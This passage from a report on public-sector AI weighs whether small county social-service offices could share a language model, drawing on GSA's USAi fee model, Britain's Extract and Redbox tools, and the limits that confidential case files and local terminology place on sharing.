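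Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the platform is good value, because GSA's price list does not give the amount of the fee. GSA official Whitman said in MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* that GSA was still working out how much value agencies saw in the platform and "how big our team needs to be to support them". Agencies' use varies so widely that a flat fee would overcharge some. The county cannot join because USAi is open only to federal agencies.

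### Sharing between small offices

Small agencies could share a model. If twenty counties the size of the hypothetical county split the cost of the small open model, each would pay about 3,600 dollars a year, or 45 dollars per caseworker, not far above the 31 dollars for Claude. One chip could probably handle the work of all twenty. The counties could also share the testing, which none of them is likely to do well alone.

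Britain's Extract is a working example of a shared tool. The Incubator built it to turn old planning documents into digital maps, and more than 120 councils use it. Planning documents suit a shared tool because they look much the same everywhere and are mostly public. Case files are confidential, so a shared host would have to keep each county's records apart and satisfy twenty legal departments that it had. Many records are not ready for any tool, and Wani notes that most of British councils' historical data is manual.

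The need for local knowledge also limits sharing between counties. In Canada the model failed on hospital initials that any caseworker in the city would have recognised. Each county would need its own list of such terms and somebody to keep it current. Results from one county's files might also mislead another county whose caseworkers write differently or whose families speak other languages.

The counties would then depend on whoever ran the shared model. A host can start charging, as GSA did, or close the service, as the Incubator did with Redbox. The trade department could carry on with Redbox because it had its own engineers. A county office with eighty caseworkers and no engineer would have to find another host or go back to its software supplier.
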